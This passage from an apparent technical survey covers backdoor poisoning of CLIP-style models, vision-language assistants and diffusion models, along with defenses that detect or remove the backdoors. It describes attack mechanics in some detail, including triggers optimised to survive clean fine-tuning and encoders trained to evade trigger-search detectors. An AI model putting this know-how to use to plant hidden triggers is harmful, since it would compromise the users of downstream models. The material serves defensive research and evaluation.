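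CleanCLIP planted a backdoor in OpenAI's much stronger model, then used 250,000 clean image-text pairs to cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17%. Accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.0%.

### A trigger chosen to survive fine-tuning

A clean CLIP model does not associate an ordinary patch with bananas. Poisoning has to create that association by changing the weights, and clean fine-tuning can partly reverse the change. BadCLIP, an earlier attack from Liang's group, avoids this by optimizing the patch before poisoning the training data. Using a clean CLIP model, the attacker adjusts the patch's pixels until pictures that carry it have embeddings close to those of both banana captions and banana pictures. Training on the poisoned data then has to change the weights less, so fine-tuning has less to reverse.

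In Liang and colleagues' tests, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate of an ordinary patch from 97.0% to 17.1%, but reduced BadCLIP's only from 98.8% to 89.6%.

### Three newer repairs

Perturb and Recover (PAR), by Singh, Croce and Hein, fine-tunes the backdoored model by disturbing it and restoring its performance with clean image-text pairs. InverTune first identifies the attacker's likely target class. To do this, it computes a patch that disrupts the model's predictions on many images and picks the class the model then predicts most often. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and tunes the model's internal activity to suppress the response to the trigger.

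GARD, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *GARD*, needs neither the target nor the trigger. For each clean image x, it searches for two altered versions whose embeddings are as far as possible from that of x. One version, x_g, has faint changes over the whole image, and the other, x_p, has a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre. If f is the image encoder, s is cosine similarity and L_CLIP is the ordinary loss on clean pairs, GARD then minimises

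L_CLIP + 0.8 · [1 − s(f(x_g), f(x))] + 0.8 · [1 − s(f(x_p), f(x))]

while treating f(x) as fixed. The last two terms move the altered images' embeddings back to that of the clean image. GARD repeats the search and the correction throughout fine-tuning.

The search works because a backdoored encoder is unusually sensitive to changes that resemble its trigger. In this test, BadCLIP's trigger was a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the bottom right corner and its target was "mushroom". A larger patch in the centre, computed without knowing the trigger or the target, raised the probability of "mushroom" more than that of any other ImageNet class. Patch changes and whole-image changes cover different triggers. Without the patch term, GARD left BadCLIP with an ASR of 99.8%. Without the whole-image term, it left BadVision, whose trigger is a faint computed pattern over the entire image, with an ASR of 36.6%.

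Wang and colleagues tested the repairs on backdoored versions of OpenAI's CLIP with a vision transformer as the image encoder. The table shows the ASR after each repair for three of their six attacks. The last column shows the average drop in zero-shot ImageNet accuracy across all six, in percentage points.

| Repair | Clean data | Ordinary patch | BadCLIP | BadVision | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
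| None | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 500,000 pairs | 44.1% | 89.6% | 38.1% | 4.3 |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 31.5% | 77.5% | 18.4% | 5.8 |
| PAR | 500,000 pairs | 41.2% | 19.6% | 11.8% | 7.8 |
| InverTune | 50,000 images | 6.1% | 4.7% | 55.7% | 2.9 |
| GARD | 20,000 labelled images | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0 |

PAR did better on ResNet-50, an older type of image network, where it left an ASR of at most 2.5% for every attack, but accuracy fell by 7.7 points. CleanCLIP left BadCLIP with an ASR of 20.0% in this test, while Liang and colleagues measured 89.6% on the same architecture, so CleanCLIP's performance depends heavily on the set-up.

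InverTune fails against BadVision because InverTune uses a patch to identify the attack's target. It misidentified the target as "maraca" when it was "mushroom". Wang and colleagues confirmed the cause by testing InverTune on a version of BadCLIP with a whole-image trigger and "banana" as the target. InverTune misidentified the target as "screen" and left an attack success rate of 72.6%, which fell to 3.5% when they supplied the correct target.

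GARD kept its advantage when all the repairs used the same 20,000 ImageNet images, so unequal data doesn't explain it. In that comparison, CleanCLIP and PAR left BadCLIP's ASR above 99%. They probably took far fewer training steps than with 500,000 pairs, so it's hard to say how much of their decline in performance comes from the data itself.

However, the accuracy figures make GARD look better than they should, because it trains on ImageNet pictures with captions such as "a photo of a mushroom" and is tested on the same classes, while CleanCLIP and PAR train on general web captions. In a separate test of matching images with captions, GARD used 20,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions. It again removed the backdoors, with an ASR of at most 2.6%, but lost an average of 3.8 points of clean accuracy. CleanCLIP lost 1.6 points but left the BadCLIP backdoor almost intact.

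GARD also needs almost perfectly clean data. Wang and colleagues added triggered images labelled with BadCLIP's target to the 20,000 clean ones. One such image raised the ASR after repair from 0.8% to 19.0%, two raised it to 68.7%, and twenty to 98.8%. A defender can inspect 20,000 images more easily than 500,000, but would have difficulty finding every faint trigger among them.

Two adaptive attacks on GARD failed, with the attack success rate below 1% after repair. In one, the attacker simulated GARD during the attack and trained the backdoor to survive it. But each simulation ran only two updates, whereas the full repair takes about 3,100, so an attacker who simulated more updates might do better.

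### Fine-tuning on selected data or parts of the model

Hossain and colleagues try to make fine-tuning more efficient by choosing the data. Their method, EftCLIP, uses the backdoored CLIP model to list the objects in a picture and a separate image-segmentation model to find each one. If CLIP lists an umbrella that the segmentation model doesn't detect, "umbrella" may be the attacker's target. EftCLIP also checks cropped regions of the picture to find the trigger and the labels it affects, and gives those labels more weight in the fine-tuning data.

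On OpenAI's model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 13.9% and accuracy was 58.2% after EftCLIP, compared with 17% and 57.0% after CleanCLIP. This is a modest gain for a method that has to examine triggered images. Hossain and colleagues supplied 500 or 1,000 of these images in their detection tests, but a defender may have none.

A defender can also fine-tune only the image encoder. Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 labelled ImageNet images and reduced the ASR of all four attacks they tested to below 0.2%. But the resulting model classifies images only into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so users who want to write their own classes still need a different repair.

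### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Training a model on a task changes its weights. Adding more of the same change strengthens the learned behaviour, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to backdoors.

Their method, TBAR, first makes the backdoor stronger. Starting from the backdoored weights θ_b, it trains the model on a small set of triggered images paired with the attacker's target, which gives new weights θ_b+t. The difference between the two estimates the direction of the backdoor, and TBAR subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights:

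θ_clean = θ_b − α · (θ_b+t − θ_b)

The defender tries several values of α and uses a small validation set to choose one that removes the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

This works only if changing the weights in the backdoor's direction affects triggered images but has little effect on clean ones. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by splitting the total change in a backdoored model's weights into a backdoor part and a remainder. Over a wide range of strengths, adding one part hardly changed the predictions that depended on the other. A direction computed from a model trained on ImageNet also transferred to a model trained on photographs of scenes, where it reduced the ASR from 91.2% to 1.0% even though the same patch had a different target.

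Across nine combinations of dataset and attack, TBAR removed over 98% of the ASR in nearly every case and kept an average of about 96% of the model's original clean accuracy. On ImageNet, for example, one model's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. TBAR also worked against BadCLIP. On a larger CLIP model, it used 1,500 triggered pairs to cut the ASR from 99.97% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.7%. CleanCLIP, with 100,000 clean pairs, left an ASR of 73.6% on that model.

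These results assume that the defender has the attacker's trigger and knows its target. When the trigger is unknown, TBAR uses DECREE to search for a substitute, then checks which class the model predicts when it is present. TBAR keeps increasing α for a while after the substitute stops working, because the real trigger often continues to weaken. This may be why TBAR succeeded while Han and colleagues' attempt to unlearn DECREE's triggers mostly failed, although the two teams tested different attacks. TBAR reduced the ASR to below 1% for three ordinary attacks on the smaller CLIP model, but the patch attack kept an ASR of 15.3% on the larger one. There is no result for BadCLIP because DECREE doesn't detect it.

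### BadCLIP++

BadCLIP++, the successor to BadCLIP, is meant to be harder to notice and harder to remove. Its trigger is a small patch that resembles a QR code, placed at a random position in the picture. The attacker inserts a phrase about the target into the original caption instead of replacing it, so part of the caption still describes the picture. Mixing the captions this way weakens the attack, and with BadCLIP's patch it lowered the ASR from 98.8% to 63.2%.

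Liang and colleagues recover the attack's lost strength by computing a patch that gathers triggered images into a tight cluster near real pictures of the target, and by poisoning a set of pairs whose mixed captions are, on average, close to the target's captions. An attacker who also controls the training can add two loss terms, one that matches the poisoned images more closely with their captions and one that discourages changes to weights that matter for clean performance.

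They also offer a mathematical reason why fine-tuning should fail. Let g_bd be the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_ft that of the clean fine-tuning loss. A fine-tuning step of size η changes the backdoor's loss by at most

−η (g_bd · g_ft) + ½ κ η² ‖g_ft‖²

where κ limits how sharply the loss curves. If triggered images lie close enough to real pictures of the target, training that improves the model on the real pictures also tends to help the backdoor. The product g_bd · g_ft is then not negative. When it is positive and the steps are small enough, fine-tuning doesn't weaken the backdoor. The argument covers small updates with the ordinary CLIP loss, and a repair such as GARD adds other terms to which it doesn't apply.

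BadCLIP++ had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.99% on OpenAI's model with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, and DECREE's detection rate was only 10%. The table shows the ASR that remained after several defenses. CleanerCLIP extends CleanCLIP with more detailed changes to the captions, and UBT looks for suspicious pairs and makes the model unlearn them.

| Defense | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|
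| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.5% | 99.99% |
| CleanCLIP | 89.6% | 99.98% |
| CleanerCLIP | 1.6% | 96.3% |
| UBT | 0.02% | 98.7% |
| RoCLIP | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defenses. SafeCLIP stopped the attack, and the ASR was below 99% under three other defenses in the table.

The most persistent version of BadCLIP++ also requires the attacker to control training. When the attacker could only poison data, BadCLIP++ had an ASR of 81.1% after CleanCLIP, lower than the original BadCLIP's 89.6%. An attacker who can only plant pictures on the web therefore benefits from BadCLIP++ mainly because its poisoned pairs are harder to spot. SafeCLIP can protect a developer against that attacker, but it can't help a user who downloads a model an attacker has trained. That user would need a repair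 such as PAR, InverTune or GARD, and Liang and colleagues tested none of these.

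## How can poisoned pairs and triggered images be detected in CLIP-style models?

Defenders can look for poisoned pairs by checking whether each caption matches its image. A photograph of a deer with a caption about bananas, for example, is suspicious even if the defender doesn't know the trigger.

The simplest check is to compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its caption, and discard the pairs with the lowest values. This fails if the embeddings come from a model trained on the same data, because training has already made poisoned images similar to their false captions, such as a photo of a deer captioned as a banana. SafeCLIP is designed to avoid this problem.

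A developer can instead take the embeddings from a CLIP model pretrained on other data, but many pairs remain ambiguous even then. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, tested image-caption similarity against nine attacks and found an average AUROC of 0.96. But catching every poisoned pair would have meant discarding 46% of the clean ones. Many clean pairs also have low similarity because web captions often describe their pictures badly. An attacker can also leave the captions unchanged and paste the trigger on pictures whose captions already mention bananas. Against this kind of attack, the AUROC was only 0.79.

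### Poisoned images as outliers

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) let the model learn the backdoor and then look for its effect on the embeddings. Poisoned images share a strong feature, the trigger, so training gathers them in a tight cluster far from the clean images. Each poisoned image therefore has close neighbours in the full dataset but usually none in a small random sample, because most of the other poisoned images are missing from it.

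Suppose one pair in 10,000 is poisoned and the defender draws a batch of 2,048 pairs. A given poisoned image in the batch has an 81% chance of being the only one. If it is, its nearest neighbours in the batch are clean images, which are far away, whereas a clean picture of a dog probably has pictures of other animals nearby.

Huang and colleagues measure this with DAO, short for dimensionality-aware outlier detection, an existing general-purpose method. Let d(q) be the distance from an image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with k = 16 by default. The score is

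DAO(q) = (1/k) Σₒ [d(q) / d(o)]^D(o)

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o, and D(o) estimates the number of dimensions in which the data around o vary. The exponent converts distances into densities. In three dimensions, a sphere of twice the radius has eight times the volume, so if q has to reach twice as far as its neighbours do to find 16 others, its surroundings are one-eighth as dense and its score is 8. A score near 1 is normal.

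With ResNet-50 as the image encoder, DAO had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 against ten poisoning attacks on Conceptual Captions. Anti-Backdoor Learning scored 0.28 against the patch attack, worse than guessing. With a vision transformer, DAO's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.98, so Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on what remains. Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but the developer first has to train a model on the suspect data, which takes about 100 GPU hours.

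The method should fail when a batch contains enough poisoned images to be each other's neighbours. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch has about 205 of them, and the AUROC fell to 0.65. Raising k to 256 brought it back to almost 1. But at a rate of 5%, a batch still has about 100 poisoned images, far more than the default k of 16, and the AUROC with that k was 0.997. So poisoned images being each other's neighbours can't fully explain the failure at 10%.

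To test DAO as a defense, Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest. The table compares the new model's ASR with that of SafeCLIP, which trains on all the data.

| Trigger | Ordinary training | SafeCLIP | DAO filter, then ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch on pictures whose captions already name the target | 95.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
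| Photo filter that changes the colours | 78.7% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Faint picture laid over the image | 75.9% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 74.7% | 30.9% | 15.0% |

SafeCLIP did much worse here against non-patch triggers than its developers' results suggest. Adding a self-supervised loss when training on the filtered data reduced the ASR to 0.3% or less for every attack. Removing a tenth of the data lowered accuracy only slightly (from 17.0% to 16.2% for the patch attack), partly because many of the outliers were useless. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

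The highest-scoring images in the unpoisoned dataset also included 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption. Huang and colleagues argue that these pictures accidentally created a backdoor. They searched for a trigger that would match any image to the cake caption, and found one with an ASR of 92.4% on their own model and 98.9% on a publicly released one. The same search with a great white shark as the target reached only 45.4% and 13.1% in two attempts. The comparison is uneven, though, because the cake search started from a picture of a birthday cake, while the shark searches started from random noise.

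### CASCADE

Chen and colleagues' own method, CASCADE, returns to the mismatch between picture and caption, but first works out how well a fitting caption would match each picture. A network taken from an image-captioning program converts the image embedding x into t̂, an estimate of the embedding of a suitable caption. If t is the embedding of the actual caption and s is cosine similarity, the disagreement is

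Δ = | s(x, t̂) − s(x, t) |

For a deer image with a correct caption, the two similarities might be 0.30 and 0.28, a difference of 0.02. With a caption about bananas, the second might drop to 0.12, raising the difference to 0.18.

CASCADE fits three bell curves to the disagreements across the dataset. It accepts a pair as clean if the pair has more than an 80% probability of belonging to the curve with the lowest disagreement, and treats the 100 pairs with the largest disagreement as poisoned. The remaining pairs go to a second stage, which uses only the captions.

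The second stage relies on the attacker's captions being alike, since they all name the same target. It uses the captions of the 100 presumed poisoned pairs as a reference set and gives each undecided caption a score A, equal to 1 minus its average similarity to the set. A low score means that the caption resembles the attacker's. To decide how high a score must be before a pair counts as clean, CASCADE uses conformal prediction, which sets thresholds by ranking a new case among known ones. It scores each reference caption against the other 99 and computes

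p = (1 + number of reference captions that score at least A) / 101

It accepts the pair as clean if p is at most ε, a limit the defender chooses. With ε = 0.05, it accepts the pair when no more than four of the 100 reference captions score as high as the new one.

If the new caption is poisoned and comes from the same distribution as the reference captions, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. Its chance of ranking in the top five and passing as clean is therefore 5/101, or just under 5%. The calibration limits the share of poisoned pairs that get through, but not how many clean pairs the method discards.

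The guarantee rests on an assumption that holds only approximately, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The reference pairs are those with the most extreme disagreement, not a random sample of the poison, and 2% to 8% of them were clean in most of the attacks tested. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage has already accepted. Even missing 5% of the poisoned pairs can be too many. If 0.5% of 3 million pairs are poisoned, 750 could get through, ten times as many as Bansal and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

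The measured results are better than the guarantee requires. Chen and colleagues tested nine attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

| Measure | Similarity alone | DAO | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average | 0.961 | 0.929 | 0.987 |
| AUROC, captions that already fit | 0.786 | 0.827 | 0.945 |
| AUROC, BadCLIP | 0.901 | 0.942 | 0.936 |
| Clean pairs discarded to catch all poison, average | 45.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
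| Clean pairs discarded to catch all poison, BadCLIP | 64.8% | 8.7% | 15.4% |

CASCADE's AUROC was 0.9999 on the seven attacks other than BadCLIP. BadCLIP is harder to detect because its trigger makes a picture resemble the target, which reduces the disagreement with the caption. After training on the pairs that CASCADE kept, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 0.12%, down from 80.4%, and accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% for clean data. Without its second stage, CASCADE discarded so many clean pairs that accuracy fell to 30.2%, and BadCLIP still had an ASR of 89.3%.

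CASCADE's advantage over DAO is less certain, because some of the figures for DAO are inconsistent. For the trigger that blends a faint picture into the image, Chen and colleagues report that DAO detected every poisoned pair while flagging 3.3% of clean pairs. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.967, but they report 0.845.

An adaptive attack on CASCADE optimises the trigger to match the target's captions and replaces the usual template captions with varied descriptions of the target. It reduced CASCADE's AUROC to 0.94, and the ASR after filtering was 11.0%, compared with 78.7% without a defense. BadCLIP++, which keeps part of each original caption, might weaken both stages further, but it was not among the nine attacks tested.

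### Checking an image against changing text

Images come without captions at run time, but the defender can write captions to compare them with. In *BDetCLIP*, Niu, He and colleagues (2024) observed that changing the text affects similarity scores less for a triggered image than for a clean one. For example, a clean picture of a goldfish matches a description of fins and orange scales better than a sentence about a goldfish followed by something irrelevant. A triggered picture's embedding depends mainly on the trigger, which is largely unrelated to such details.

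BDetCLIP asks a language model to write several descriptions of each class, and one short random sentence to add to the phrase "a photo of a goldfish". If d_y is the average embedding of the descriptions for class y, and r_y that of the phrase with the random sentence, the score of an image with embedding x is

Ω(x) = Σ_y [s(x, d_y) − s(x, r_y)]

BDetCLIP flags images with a low score. It needs only black-box access to image and text embeddings, the list of classes, and a few clean images to set the threshold. Unlike the Platonic defense, it doesn't need a trusted second encoder.

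On ImageNet, BDetCLIP's average AUROC over four attacks was 0.946 to 0.975, depending on the target, while STRIP's was below 0.46. Once its texts were ready, BDetCLIP checked 50,000 images in about three minutes. TeCo, which distorts each image in many ways, took more than ten hours and was slightly less accurate.

Against BadCLIP, the AUROC was only 0.694. It rose to 0.909 after the model was fine-tuned with CleanCLIP, although the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time, so a repair that fails to remove a backdoor can still make it easier to detect. When Niu and colleagues raised the limit on the random text from 10 words to 30, the AUROC for one attack dropped from 0.887 to 0.644. They did not test an adaptive attack.

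### Removing the suspicious region

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes CLIPGuard, which tries to erase the trigger from a suspicious image and classify the rest of the picture instead of rejecting it.

CLIPGuard divides the image into a grid, typically 8 by 8, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. Covering a cell that contains the trigger should cause a large shift. An image-segmentation model then outlines the objects in the most sensitive cells, and CLIPGuard fills in each outlined region with plausible background. It scores each region by how far this edit moves the embedding and how much it lowers the image's similarity to its best-matching captions. If the combined score is high enough, CLIPGuard keeps the filled-in version.

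This detection method needs embeddings and similarity scores but no weights, training data or clean images. However, its thresholds depend on the dataset, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't explain how a defender without clean images would choose them.

CLIPGuard cut the attack success rate from over 93% to between 1% and 6.2% for each of the seven attacks tested, most of which were planted by poisoning 10% of the data used to fine-tune CLIP. On STL-10, accuracy fell by five to six percentage points on average. The defense took 0.16 seconds on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the larger ImageNet images.

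These results warrant caution. Accuracy before any defense was only 56% to 62% on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, about what OpenAI's CLIP achieves on all 1,000. CLIPGuard also did almost as well against a transparent overlay as against a patch, although erasing one region should leave much of an overlay in place. The tests included no adaptive attack, such as one that splits the trigger into several weak pieces to try to keep any single cell from standing out.

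Attackers can plant a backdoor during prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP to a task by learning the text prompts and leaving both encoders unchanged. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) points out that poisoning this step moves the text embeddings, so checks on the image encoder miss the backdoor. Its detector searches for a trigger for each class and can use unrelated images to do so.

### Assistants that read images

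Assistants such as LLaVA pass a picture through a vision encoder, often CLIP's, and then a small adapter converts the result into tokens for a language model. Developers commonly leave the encoder unchanged, so a backdoor in the encoder can affect every assistant that uses it.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, introduced BadVision, an attack that works when the attacker controls the encoder. It is one of the attacks whose backdoors GARD removed from CLIP. The attacker computes a faint pattern that moves any picture's representation towards that of a chosen image, then trains the encoder to strengthen the effect. When a picture contains the pattern, an assistant built on the encoder describes the chosen image instead of the real one and can repeat the mistake throughout a conversation. The attack success rate was over 99%. DECREE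 misses the backdoor because the training also teaches the encoder to ignore other computed patterns, including those that DECREE's search tends to find.

The evidence is weaker for attackers who can only poison captioned images. In Liu and Zhang's test, Carlini and Terzis's attack raised the average similarity between triggered pictures and a chosen target image only from 0.232 to 0.265, and BadCLIP raised it to 0.244. These attacks evidently can't make an assistant process a triggered picture as if it were the chosen target image. They might still make it misidentify an object, which the similarity figures don't measure.

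Most defenses for these assistants address a different attack, in which the encoder is clean and the attacker poisons the data used to fine-tune the adapter. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted such backdoors in LLaVA with 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned, so that a trigger made the model output a fixed phrase. Distorting the pixels hardly weakened the backdoor, but making the model spread its attention evenly over the picture disabled it, even with the trigger intact.

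CleanSight relies on the trigger drawing attention away from the user's question. It divides the attention on image tokens by the attention on the question's tokens for each attention head (one of the parallel units that decide which tokens to use) in the model's middle layers. It compares these ratios with those for a small set of clean examples and flags an input whose ratios deviate more than those of 99% of the clean examples. CleanSight then blocks the image tokens that receive unusually high attention, and the model answers from the rest. The defender needs white-box access but doesn't have to retrain anything.

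*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a similar signal at an earlier stage, to discard fine-tuning examples on which the model's attention is abnormally concentrated. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) repairs the finished model by removing some directions from the change that fine-tuning made to its weights. This cut the attack success rate to 0% in a test on LLaVA, and the paper reports that the method also works when the attacker fine-tunes the vision encoder.

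Zhang and colleagues assume that a defender can rule out a tampered encoder by comparing it with the official release, but this doesn't help if the official release is itself backdoored. CleanSight may also miss BadVision, whose triggered pictures give the language model input resembling that from ordinary pictures of something else, so they need not produce unusual attention. Repairing the encoder with GARD before building the assistant might help, but Wang and colleagues tested that repair on image classification.

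Checking only the image may not be enough. *Under the Skin* (2026) shows that a backdoor planted with a trigger in one kind of input can respond to a trigger in another. An attacker can transfer the trigger without changing the model's weights because the model represents both kinds of input in a shared space.

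## How can a trigger in a diffusion model's starting noise be found?

A diffusion model that works without a prompt has only one input, its starting noise, so the earliest attacks on these models put the trigger there. If the noise contains a grey square, for example, the backdoored model generates the same picture every time. The trigger also changes what the network outputs at each denoising step, and a defender can search for that change.

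### How the attacks shift the noise

In ordinary training, the developer mixes a picture x with noise ε, whose pixel values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After t steps the mixture is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls from 1 to almost 0 by the last step, T. The network learns to predict ε from the mixture.

BadDiffusion adds a second process for the attacker's trigger r and target picture y. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, write its mixture as

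xₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r

The backdoored noising process starts with the target picture and ends with noise plus the whole trigger. When √ᾱₜ is 0.5, the mixture contains the target and the trigger, each at half strength. A network trained to reverse both this process and the ordinary one turns ordinary noise into ordinary pictures, and noise with the trigger into the target.

TrojDiff adds the trigger at a different rate and can also weaken the noise, which lets the attacker blend a whole picture into the noise instead of a patch. According to An and colleagues, activating this backdoor also requires switching the model to a separate generation procedure. VillanDiffusion extends BadDiffusion to other types of diffusion model and to faster samplers, which denoise in perhaps 50 steps instead of 1,000. All three attacks change the noising process, so the attacker has to control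 the training.

### When an attacker controls the noise

An and colleagues imagine a start-up that downloads a backdoored model and sells access to it. An attacker could then make the service produce an illegal picture by putting the trigger in the starting noise. This works only if the service lets customers supply that noise instead of drawing it itself.

The threat is more realistic when the model also takes a picture as input. In inpainting, a user uploads a picture with a missing region and the model fills it in. BadDiffusion can make an inpainting model draw the target whenever the uploaded picture contains the trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) did the same to a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. A small network produces a different faint trigger for each picture, and the model then draws the target whatever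 the instructions are.

### Elijah

Elijah, An and colleagues' defense, relies on the fact that the trigger's effect has to survive each denoising step. If the first step removed it completely, the second would receive ordinary noise and the model would draw an ordinary picture. An and colleagues therefore expect the trigger to shift the network's output by an amount proportional to the trigger itself. On clean noise the output should average zero, because the network is predicting noise whose mean is zero. Elijah searches for a trigger τ that minimises

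‖ E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ ‖

Here M is the network, T is the noisiest step, where generation begins, and E is an average over many samples of noise. The search uses only step T because the defender already knows what the input at that step looks like and doesn't have to run the model to get it. An and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 on some of their models and chose 0.5.

An empty trigger (τ = 0) also minimizes the loss, because it makes both terms about zero. The search simply starts from random values between 0 and 1 and runs for a limited time, in the hope that on a backdoored model it will find a working trigger before it reaches zero.

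Elijah then adds the recovered trigger to 16 samples of noise, generates a picture from each and computes two scores. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of pictures, which is low if the model keeps generating the same target. The total-variation score measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. It is low if the model generates a normal target picture, but tends to be high for a clean model, which produces noisy, low-quality pictures from noise it wasn't trained on. The defender can set a threshold for either score using only clean models, or train a small classifier on both scores if they have models backdoored by another attack.

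To remove the backdoor, Elijah makes a frozen copy M_f of the network and trains the original, M, to minimise

‖ M(ε + τ) − M_f(ε) ‖ + ‖ M(ε) − M_f(ε) ‖ + the ordinary training loss

The first term teaches the network to respond to triggered noise as the copy responds to clean noise. The copy stays fixed because training could otherwise make the response to clean noise resemble the backdoor. The second term keeps the network's response to clean noise unchanged. These two terms disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates, but a new search found another trigger that still produced the target. An and colleagues therefore added the ordinary loss, using either 10% of the real training data or the same number of pictures generated by the backdoored model. Both worked equally well, so the defender needs no real data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10% of real data left the ASR close to 100%.

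An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. With the trained classifier, detection accuracy was 98.4% for TrojDiff and 100% for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, though each test included only about 30 clean models. Removing the backdoors cut the ASR by 96% for one type of model and by 100% for the rest, while FID worsened by an average of 3%. They also tried two adaptive attacks, but neither produced a working backdoor. One suppressed the shift at the first denoising step, and the other introduced it only at the second.

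### TERD

Mo and colleagues point out that TrojDiff trains the network to predict only the noise, so its output needn't contain the trigger in the way Elijah assumes. Their own defense, TERD, avoids having to guess λ. It supposes that the network outputs the noise plus some unknown multiple of the trigger. If the defender adds the same trigger to two samples of noise, ε₁ and ε₂, and subtracts each sample from the corresponding output, the two remainders should be equal. TERD therefore minimises

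‖ [M(x₁) − ε₁] − [M(x₂) − ε₂] ‖ − μ‖r‖

where x₁ and x₂ are the two mixtures and r is now the candidate trigger. The last term, with a small weight μ, rewards a larger trigger and so steers the search away from the empty one.

The mixtures should also contain the target picture, which the defender doesn't have, so TERD works in two stages. It first estimates a rough trigger from the noisiest steps, where the picture's share is so small that random noise can replace it. It then uses the rough trigger to generate a picture in ten quick denoising steps, and refines the trigger using that picture in place of the unknown target. Over the three attacks, the recovered triggers were an average distance of 18.3 from the real ones, compared with 21.9 for the first stage alone and 32.8 for Elijah. The search took 11 to 24 minutes on one graphics card.

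TERD can use the recovered trigger to screen incoming noise. It computes how probable the noise is under the ordinary bell curve and under one centred on the trigger, and rejects the input if the second probability is higher. When both curves have the same spread, this means rejecting noise that is closer to the trigger than to zero. If the recovered trigger is exact, an error occurs only when the noise deviates by at least half the trigger's length in one direction. For a trigger of length 10, that distance is five standard deviations, and a deviation that large happens about three times in ten million.

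TERD decides whether a model is backdoored by measuring, at each pixel, how far the noise distribution centred on the recovered trigger is from the ordinary one. A trigger spread over the whole image raises the average of these differences, and a patch raises their variance. On a clean model the recovered trigger should be close to zero, so both numbers stay low. The test doesn't depend on the generated pictures, which matters because TrojDiff can defeat a score of how alike those pictures are by planting several targets at once.

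Mo and colleagues report that their method made no errors in either kind of detection. Elijah did far worse in their tests than in An and colleagues' tests. With a trained classifier, it missed 48% of the models backdoored by BadDiffusion, and in the TrojDiff test it flagged every model, including the clean ones. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the inaccurate triggers Elijah recovers, which often fail to produce the target picture.

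### Harder triggers

TERD in turn did badly in tests by Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*. Their defense, PureDiffusion, extends Elijah's search from the first denoising step to the first 50. This requires a value of λ for each step, which they derive from the way each attack adds its trigger. For BadDiffusion it is

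λₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ)

where αₜ plays the same role for a single step as ᾱₜ does for all steps up to t. At the noisiest step ᾱₜ is almost 0 and αₜ is close to 1, so λ is about 0.5, the value that An and colleagues had found by trial. PureDiffusion then refines the trigger with a loss much like TERD's. It flags a model if the recovered trigger makes the generated pictures at least five times more alike, or if the trigger itself differs too much from ordinary noise.

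The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected. The default triggers, such as a grey box, come with the attacks. The difficult triggers include large stop signs and warning signs.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 89.1% | 96.2% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 25.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | Default | 43.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
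| TrojDiff | Difficult | 15.9% | 65.5% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 11.5% | 88.9% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 8.2% | 5.8% | 76.2% |

PureDiffusion wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean models. However, the defender has to know which attack to expect in order to choose the right formula for λ. Truong and Le also suggest planting a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and measuring λ there, but this still requires choosing an attack to imitate. They offer this method for defenders who can't read the model's weights, but it is hard to see how such a defender could make and retrain a copy.

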